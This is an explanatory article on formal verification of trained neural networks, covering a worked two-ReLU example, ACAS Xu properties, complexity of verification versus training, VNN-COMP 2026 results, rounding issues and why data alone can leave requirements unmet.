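# Verifying Neural Networks with Fixed Weights, and Teaching Them What Data Leaves Out

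## What a verifier checks and what training does

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers choose its general form, and training then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs come close to those in the examples. Neural network verification tries to prove facts about the trained network, such as that an aircraft advisory network never picks the worst manoeuvre in a given situation, or that an image classifier keeps its label when a few pixels change. The programs that attempt these proofs, called verifiers, are nearly always run after training on a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) attribute this order to ordinary training, which is "purely data-driven and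 thus agnostic to verification properties".

### A network with two weights

A network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightness, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible action. The letter θ stands for all the weights. A different θ gives a different function, even when the general form stays the same.

Most networks in the verification literature get their bends from one simple function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Two ReLUs are enough for a working example:

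y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 0.5)

If the weights are a = 2 and b = −4, the second ReLU is zero for x from 0 to 0.5, so y = 2x, which climbs from 0 to 1. Beyond 0.5 both terms are nonzero, and y = 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x, which falls to 0 at x = 1. The graph between 0 and 1 is a tent with its peak at x = 0.5.

Practical networks have the same kinds of parts, but more of them. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. One image classifier used as a benchmark in the field's annual competition has 138 million weights.

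### What training does

Suppose the tent network has two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 0), so inputs 0 and 1 should both give output 0. A loss measures how wrong the network is on one example, and training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over all examples. The network's output is always 0 at x = 0 and is a + b/2 at x = 1, so with squared error as the loss, the average loss is ½(a + b/2)².

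The usual method is gradient descent. It works out how steeply the average loss rises with each weight, then moves that weight the other way by the slope times a chosen step size. Start at a = 3 and b = −3.5. The output at x = 1 is 1.25, the loss is about 0.78, and the slopes are 1.25 for a and 0.625 for b. One step of size 0.8 takes a down to 2 and b down to −4. The loss is now exactly zero, both slopes are zero, and training stops. (Real training takes a great many small steps and rarely lands on zero.)

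### What a property is

Now suppose an engineer also knows that y must stay at or below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1, perhaps because a pipe bursts at higher pressure. Neither example contains this fact. The network breaks the rule for every x strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the range, and at x = 0.5 it gives y = 1, twice the limit. It obeys the rule at the two examples, which are at x = 0 and x = 1.

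The engineer's rule is a property, a precise statement about the outputs for a stated set of inputs. Nearly all properties in this field have the form

for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

where P describes the inputs in question and Q describes what the outputs must then be like. For the tent, P is "0 ≤ x ≤ 1" and Q is "y ≤ 0.5". The properties that a network must have, written in a formal language, make up its specification.

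One of the ten ACAS Xu properties is an example of this form, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives its numbers. P covers the situations in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Q requires that "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is necessary, does not get the highest of the five scores. ACAS Xu chooses the action with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the worst action. P is based on what the sensor readings mean and does not refer to any training example.

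Robustness is the property that verification papers study most, and it does start from examples. A network is robust around an input x̂ if small changes to x̂ make only small changes to the output:

for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for distance, ε is the largest input change that counts as small, and δ is the largest output change the engineer will accept. For classifiers, many papers instead define robustness as the label staying correct across the whole ε-region. The tent network's slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction, so it meets the distance definition at both of its training examples with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. It still breaks the pressure limit between those examples.

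### What a verifier can report

A verifier takes a network, a property and usually a time limit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a search for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The verifier either proves that no counterexample exists, finds one, or stops without an answer.

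A verifier can reach all three outcomes on the tent network. For the limit y ≤ 0.5, it can return x = 0.5 as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. The weaker limit y ≤ 1 can be proved in two cases, since the output is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x beyond that, and neither exceeds 1 in its range. But a verifier may instead use interval bound propagation, which needs less computation and finds guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so 2·ReLU(x) is at most 2 and −4·ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0, and therefore y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1, because the method ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x. A verifier with no better method would have to stop without an answer, although the property holds.

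A verifier that stops short like this can still be sound, because soundness requires only that it never declares a false property proved. A gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the loss towards an input that breaks the property, provides much less assurance. Kwiatkowska (2019) notes in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that a counterexample may still exist when such a search finds none.

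In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested their verifier, Neurify, with a limit of one hour per property. On ACAS Xu, it proved 141 properties, found counterexamples to 37 and ran out of time on none. On a self-driving network with over 10,000 ReLUs, it proved 80, found counterexamples to 82 and ran out of time on 58. The self-driving properties required the steering angle to change by less than 30 degrees when the camera image changed slightly in its pixels, brightness or contrast.

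The tools have improved considerably since then, and the competition now bases its scoring on the three results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Soundness is a property of the method on paper, though, and the software that implements it has bugs like any other software. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. The winner had one such result, and an early prototype had 955.

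### Two complaints

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) opened *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* by complaining that learning from data alone "often fails to capture underlying background knowledge", and that verifiers "typically assume a trained network with fixed weights" and do not target the learning process.

Background knowledge here means facts about the task that people know but the training examples do not state. The pressure limit is one such fact. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) takes a more everyday example from a classifier that lists the faces visible in a picture of a die. Some combinations are impossible because opposite faces are never visible at once. People know this from handling dice, but the labels list only the faces visible in each picture.

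The first complaint has wide support among people who work on verification. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) identifies the biggest obstacle to verification as the failure of most networks to learn the property from their training set, rather than the difficulty of the mathematics or the size of the networks. Cordeiro and colleagues go further and call robustness a property that networks "cannot learn from data alone", because it covers inputs that are not in the data. Their claim is fair as a warning that the data do not guarantee robustness, but too strong if it means that a network can never turn out robust by luck, as the tent did around its two examples.

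In a 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without aiming for any particular property. It classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. They then tested whether every output stayed within 0.05 of its original value when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. This property held in 85.64% of cases under random changes but in only 0.49% under attack. Pixel changes of that size are easy to see and the limit on the output is tight, so the network may still read digits well, but its accuracy was a very poor guide to whether it satisfied this property. The 0.49% is the network's attack-tested satisfaction, the share of test cases in which an attack finds no violation. Verified satisfaction, the share in which a sound verifier proves the property, cannot be higher on the same cases.

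The second complaint comes from Kwiatkowska, who noted in 2019 that the methods in her survey assume fixed weights and "therefore yield deterministic robustness guarantees". She was interested in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, so a guarantee for them is itself a probability. Flinkow and colleagues repeated the observation in 2023, but they were concerned about autonomous systems that keep learning after deployment, because their weights change after a verifier has checked them.

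The two complaints are separate problems, although both seem to imply that verification and training should be combined. The first is about which θ training produces, and the second is about which values of θ a proof covers.

The tent network shows that solving one problem does not solve the other. Suppose training had ended at a = 1 and b = −2. These weights also fit both examples exactly, and the peak is 0.5, so the pressure limit holds and a verifier can prove it. This resolves the first complaint. But if later training moves a to 1.2, the output at x = 0.5 becomes 0.6, and the old proof does not apply to the new network. Now consider every network with a between 1.9 and 2.1, a range around the original a = 2, whatever the value of b. At x = 0.5 the output is a/2, which is at least 0.95. This argument covers infinitely many networks, so it does not assume fixed weights, but it proves that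 all of them break the limit.

The evidence confirms that the complaints are independent. To support the first, that data alone is not enough, Flinkow and colleagues cite the 2018 work on Neurify, which ran a verifier on frozen networks. The remedy they test in 2023, an extra term in the training loss, is aimed only at this first complaint. They note that it does not formally guarantee any property, and they leave to future work whether it could help show that properties survive retraining.

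### Where a requirement can enter

The proposed answers differ mainly in the stage at which the requirement comes in.

- Before training, engineers can gather or generate more data where the requirement matters, such as an example at x = 0.5 for the tent.
- They can build the requirement into the network's form so that no choice of weights can break it, for instance by making the output min(y, 0.5).
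- They can put the requirement into the training loss as a penalty, such as max(y − 0.5, 0), which a differentiable logic produces from the logical formula.
- They can use a verifier, or the guaranteed limits that verifiers compute, while training is still under way, and let the results steer the weights.
- They can leave training as it is and prove the property afterwards, on the frozen network, rejecting the network if the proof fails.
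- Or they can prove the property for a whole safe weight region, as Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do, so that any later update that stays inside the region keeps the guarantee.

In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) recommend training a network to satisfy a constraint before trying to verify that it does. This is part of a loop called continuous verification, which consists of training the network, attempting the proof, and training again if the proof fails. Each proof attempt still applies to one network with fixed weights.

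## The case for proving properties of a finished network

A proof about a frozen network applies to the same network that will later run in the aircraft or car. Mislabelled examples, a bug in the training code or an unlucky random start can do harm only through the weights. A verifier works directly on the weights, so it doesn't require information about how they were produced. A company could keep its training data secret and still give a regulator two files, one with the network and one with the property, and the regulator could run any verifier on them. Methods that target the property during training also need this check, unless they come with their own guarantee.

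Outsiders can also repeat the work. Ladner and colleagues ran all thirteen tools in the 2026 competition themselves, on rented machines of equal cost, and published the networks, properties and results. A proof is harder to confirm than a counterexample because the competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check, though the organizers list this as a long-term goal. For now, the practical check is to run a second verifier written by other people.

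### Two different questions

There is also a mathematical reason to freeze the weights. A verifier receives θ and has to decide whether

for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Someone who wants a correct network, and does not have one yet, faces a different question:

is there a θ such that, for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))?

When the weights θ are fixed, the verifier only has to search for an input x that violates the property, and a single such x disproves it. If θ is also unknown, checking each candidate θ is a full verification problem.

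The tent network from the previous section, y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 0.5), illustrates the difference. With a = 2 and b = −4, a counterexample to the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5 is an x between 0 and 1 that makes y greater than 0.5. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Below x = 0.5 only the first is on, so a counterexample must satisfy x ≤ 0.5 and 2x > 0.5. Above 0.5 both are on, so it must satisfy x ≥ 0.5 and 2 − 2x > 0.5. These inequalities are linear, meaning that the unknown is multiplied only by known numbers, and standard methods solve long lists of them quickly. Here the counterexamples are all x strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

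If the weights are unknown as well, 2x becomes a·x, a product of two unknowns. The tent is small enough that we can eliminate x by hand. Its graph is made of straight pieces, so the highest point is at the end of a piece, and we only need to check x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The outputs are 0, a/2 and a + b/2. Fitting the two training examples makes the last output zero, and the limit then holds exactly when a ≤ 1.

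That was easy because the bend stayed at 0.5. Ordinary training moves the bends too, so suppose the second ReLU is ReLU(x − c), where c is another weight between 0 and 1. For a network that fits the examples and has a positive a, the peak is now at x = c, its height is a·c, and the limit becomes a·c ≤ 0.5. The weights a = 2 and c = 0.25 satisfy this limit, and so do a = 1 and c = 0.5. But the weights halfway between them, a = 1.5 and c = 0.375, give a peak of 0.5625, which exceeds it. This can't happen with linear inequalities, because a point halfway between two solutions is always a solution. In deeper networks, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, and the formulas become more complicated.

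*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the first verifier to handle networks the size of ACAS Xu, depended on the weights being fixed. It allowed a multiplication in its formulas only if at least one of the two factors was a constant, such as a fixed weight.

Complexity theory gives a rough measure of the gap. For a ReLU network with fixed weights and linear conditions P and Q, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete: a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When the weights are unknown, even fitting a finite list of examples is probably harder. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that this fitting problem is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with whole-number coefficients, is zero for some real values of its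 variables. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to this polynomial problem, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP. The result holds even for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one layer of ReLUs. Some of the paper's training sets contain only whole numbers but require irrational weights for a perfect fit.

The idea is older than ReLU verification. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang proved a version in 1992 for networks with some of the weights given, and Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved one in 2021 for networks with no weights given. All these results concern fitting examples, which is an easy case of asking whether a suitable θ exists, because each example is a property whose P picks out a single point. Allowing requirements on whole ranges of inputs cannot make the general problem easier.

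These results concern perfect fits in the worst case, and gradient descent routinely finds good weights for very large networks, though without any guarantee. Even for perfect fits, some cases are easier. With a single output neuron the training problem is only NP-complete, and a network with more hidden neurons than examples can always fit them exactly, provided that no two examples contradict each other. Highly optimized general-purpose solvers can handle many NP-complete problems in practice, but Bertschinger and colleagues note that no such solvers exist for ∃ℝ-complete problems. Fixing the weights changes the question to one for which good solvers exist.

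### From every case to a few

The simplest complete method tries every on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Fixing a pattern makes the problem linear, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

The same patterns explain why the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had argued for using the counterexample itself as the hint, since anyone can feed it through the network. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the counterexample is a list of real numbers, and nobody had shown that they could be written in a reasonable number of digits. They used the on/off pattern as the hint instead, because it takes one bit per ReLU and leaves only a linear problem to solve.

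To show that the problem is also as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues turned a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − x is the negation of x, and a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

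1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if any condition is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses. If some input makes the sum equal to the number of clauses, that input solves the puzzle.

But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it excluded none. They replaced it with ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes every other input. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this half of the proof in another way. The conclusion still holds after the repairs, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) strengthens it. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks in which every weight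 and bias takes one of three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case, and verifiers are often much faster than it suggests, because they can rule out most patterns without looking at them. On the tent, if x runs from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is never off, which already leaves only the second to decide. Bounds can often avoid even that decision. Interval bound propagation got no further than y ≤ 2 on the tent. Linear bounds do better because they keep track of x. Whether it is on or off, ReLU(z) is at least α·z for any α from 0 to 1, so

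y = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 0.5) = (2 − 4α)x + 2α

With α = 0 or α = 1, this again gives y ≤ 2. With α = 0.5, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, the exact height of the peak. The verifier finds this bound without splitting any cases.

Now let x run from −1 to 1. The first ReLU may now be on or off too, so the verifier must also bound it from above. The best straight line above ReLU(x) on this range is 0.5(x + 1), and the best limit on y is then 1.5, at α = 0.25. That is too loose to prove y ≤ 1, so the verifier splits the range at x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the calculation in the previous paragraph shows that y ≤ 1.

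This procedure, called branch and bound, is the core of the leading tools. The tools compute bounds, stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split a ReLU or the input range and start again on each part. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes slopes like α using gradients, and its β technique accounts for each split when computing the bounds. Both steps run on graphics processors.

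Reluplex instead treated the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. It temporarily allowed their values to violate the ReLU function and repaired them as the search went on. It split a ReLU into separate on and off cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to resolve all the others.

### ACAS Xu

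The collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft was originally a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the advice for each situation. Its size was a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained the 45 networks, which need under 3 megabytes in total, to imitate it. Earlier certification had relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot rule out a fault in a situation that nobody simulated.

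The five inputs are:

- the distance to the other aircraft, ρ, in feet
- the direction in which the other aircraft lies, φ, as an angle from one's own heading
- the other aircraft's heading relative to one's own, ψ, also an angle
- one's own speed, v_own, in feet per second
- the other aircraft's speed, v_int, in feet per second

Two further quantities determine which of the 45 networks to use: the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). Each network scores clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

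Property 3 covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with angles in radians, P is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ φ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and Q is

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

An angle of 3.10 is just short of a half turn, so the two aircraft point almost directly at each other. At these speeds, they close the gap in less than a second. A counterexample must have a "clear" score no higher than any of the other four, which adds four linear inequalities.

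Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and the first proofs came out as follows.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower aircraft: "clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved |
| 4. Straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | all proved |
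| 5. Near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6. Sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved |
| 7. Large height difference: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8. Large height difference after "weak left": "clear" or weak left | 1 | counterexample |
| 9. Nearby aircraft after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10. Far-away aircraft: "clear" | 1 | proved |

Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases and found 36 counterexamples. It was slow, and property 1 alone took over four and a half days of computing and about 1.5 million splits. But general-purpose solvers did much worse, even on eight much simpler questions about two of the networks. With four hours for each question, the best of these solvers answered three, and two others answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

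The two properties that failed were 2 and 8. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. In the counterexample to property 8, the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network.

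ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases, and allows 116 seconds for each case. In 2026, three tools settled every case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

### The state of the art in 2026

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The table shows how many were settled by each of the four leading tools and by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

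| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had AI write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak think may be new. It had no wrong results in the main track. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when Vibecheck did not yet exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools that year.

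The 94% share depends heavily on the choice of instances, so it doesn't show that the problem is almost solved. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose two networks have about 4,000 parameters each (the weights, including the constants that a network adds). Without safeNLP, the winner's share is 91%. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, but it removed the easiest cases from several of these, which lowers everyone's share. SuperSimple is useful for comparison because it only runs a gradient-based attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the progress from the more advanced methods is in proving properties.

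Verification tools have also made progress on 3-SAT puzzles, the kind used to prove that the problem is NP-hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, half of them solvable. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool proved all 18 of the network's properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. Some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values. A small set of allowed inputs tends to leave most ReLUs fixed on or off, and the number of parameters then matters much less for verification.

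Vision transformers show the opposite. The two in the benchmark process images using the kind of network behind today's language models. They have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as VGG16. They were kept small to make verification feasible, and they classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The properties allow each pixel to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties, and Vibecheck proved 111.

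A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence. The benchmark excludes nearly all cases in which an attack finds a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported every case as proved would probably have received full marks. ACT had ten wrong results elsewhere in the competition.

Other benchmarks remain hard for every tool. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use a function that jumps between two values, although the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

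None of the competition's networks is a language model. The safeNLP benchmark comes closest, since its networks classify sentences, for example by whether they ask if the user is talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

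Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and a network adds thousands of terms in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that tools verify a translation of the network into a standard file format, ONNX, whose documentation describes some operations only loosely. A proof therefore covers an idealized version of the network rather than the exact one that will run, though the two normally behave almost identically.

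Rounding errors also affect the verifier's own arithmetic. Exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilt their equations when it exceeded one millionth. They said this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's makers claim their tool is sound despite rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor, not a graphics card.

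Rounding made the competition's old rules contradictory. The organizers used to accept a counterexample if it broke the property within a small tolerance. The tent network's output never exceeds 1, so a tool that proves y ≤ 1 is right. But the output at x = 0.5 is exactly 1, which is within any tolerance of breaking the limit, so the organizers would also have accepted x = 0.5 as a counterexample. The tolerance also applied to the inputs. For the property that y is never negative for x between 0 and 1, a tool could have offered x = 1.00001, which is outside the range and gives y = −0.00002.

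In 2026 the organizers changed the rules. A counterexample's input must now satisfy P exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

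Contradictory answers can still both earn points, and the published scores show that this happened in a cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples to the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples to 17. At least one instance must therefore have received both answers, yet none of the three tools lost points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise, because the reference run is itself rounded and a different computer might give a different verdict on a borderline case.

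An engineer can allow for rounding by leaving a margin, for instance by proving that the pressure stays below 0.49 when the pipe can take 0.5. This works if someone has shown that the rounding error cannot exceed the margin. Otherwise, the proof is still much better evidence than a test, but it does not guarantee how the running program will behave.

### When the proof fails

The more serious limit is that a verifier does not show how to repair a network. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer learns only an input on which the network fails. If it times out, the engineer does not learn even that. Katz and colleagues could not use Reluplex to correct the faulty advice under property 8. They planned to retrain the network, but any earlier proofs about it would not apply to the retrained version.

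A successful proof can also leave out what people care about. Each ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice at a time, and none states that aircraft following the advice will not collide. Proving that they will not collide requires a model of how the aircraft move and how each decision changes the next inputs. A separate competition covers such feedback loops, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools that worked on 12 benchmarks.

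Rejecting a bad network is useful when a better one is available. But if training keeps producing networks that break the same rule, more proof attempts will only confirm the failure, and the engineer has to find out why the examples did not teach the rule.

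## Why fitting the data can leave a requirement unmet, and the case for more data

The tent network, y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 0.5), has zero training loss on its two examples whenever b = −2a, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights. The height of the peak is a/2, so the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5 holds only for pairs with a ≤ 1, but pairs with a > 1 fit the two examples equally well.

### Many networks fit the same examples

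The pair that training ends on depends on the starting values of a and b. The slope of the loss for b is always half the slope for a, so each step of gradient descent changes b by half as much as a, and a − 2b stays constant. At the end b = −2a, so a − 2b equals 5a, and the final a is one fifth of the starting value of a − 2b. Starting from a = 3 and b = −3.5, training ends at a = 2, and the network breaks the limit. Starting from a = 1 and b = −1, it ends at a = 0.6, with a peak of 0.3, and the network stays within the limit.

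Engineers normally pick the starting weights at random, so the same program and data can produce a safe network on one run and an unsafe one on the next, both with perfect scores. This is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a common problem in practice, because networks with equally good test results can behave very differently once people use them.

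An obvious remedy is to add a third example at x = 0.5. The engineer has to choose an output for it, although the limit only rules out some outputs. If the choice is 0.5, then a must be 1 and b must be −2, and the limit holds everywhere. One extra example was enough because this network can only take very simple shapes. Suppose training can also move the bend, so that the second ReLU is ReLU(x − c). Then for every c between 0 and 1, some a and b fit all three examples. With c = 0.9, a = 1 and b = −10, the outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1 are correct, but the output at x = 0.9 is 0.9. The limit holds only if c is 0.5.

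A finite set of checks can prove a claim about every input if we also know a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose the slope always stays between −2 and 2, and the output is at most 0.49 at every multiple of 0.01 from x = 0 to x = 1. Every input in that range is within 0.005 of a checked one, so the output can't exceed 0.5 anywhere in it. This takes 101 checks for one input variable. ACAS Xu has five, which would take about 10 billion checks at the same spacing. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so trying only two values for each pixel would take about 10²³⁶ checks. The limit on the slope also needs a separate proof, because the examples can't establish it.

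This gap between examples became famous through image classifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the discovery to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and others, which showed that even the most accurate classifiers could give a different answer after pixel changes that no person would notice. Cordeiro and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in 2025.

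### When every label obeys the rule

The tent's examples gave no information about pressure at x = 0.5. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would learn a rule that every label in a large data set obeyed. They used 22 videos of road traffic, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels for what the thing is, what it is doing and where it is.

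Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light is never red and green at once, and anything that is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. They kept a rule only if it held for every box in the data. This excluded "pedestrians should cross at crossings", since pedestrians don't always do so. It also excluded the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the camera, which some mislabelled boxes broke. The final rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

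They then trained six detectors on the labels alone. Each detector gives every label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the labels that score above a threshold. At every threshold tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six detectors sometimes reported the same light as both red and green.

Classifiers with several labels usually learn from a loss that treats each label separately and has no term for impossible combinations. Suppose a detector cannot make out the colour of distant lights, half of which are red and half green. The loss is then lowest when the detector gives both red and green a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4 it reports both colours, and with a threshold of 0.6 it reports neither, although every light in the data is labelled with exactly one colour.

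The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, however, because many of the violations are probably missing labels, especially at high thresholds. Two of the rules require labels: every box must contain some road user or traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must have a location. A detector that reports no labels breaks both, and most predictions broke about two rules. The detectors were also not very accurate, scoring between 27.6 and 30.8 out of 100 on the standard measure. The most accurate one broke the rules more often than the least accurate one, but six detectors of similar quality are weak evidence about how often a much better one would break them.

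### Rare cases

Some requirements matter most in situations that almost never occur. Wang and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The self-driving network they checked learned from 101,396 training images. If a dangerous situation turns up in one image in a million, and the images are independent, a data set of this size has about a 90% chance of not containing it. If it does contain one such image, that image has only about 0.001% of the weight in the average loss, so getting it right during training would reduce that loss very little.

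More data is a good answer to this problem. Engineers can stage or simulate the rare situation, or repeat the few examples they have. But they must first think of the situation, such as a white truck against a bright sky.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very well by a method that has little to do with the rule people had in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this by training a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in a sequence of planetary positions. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

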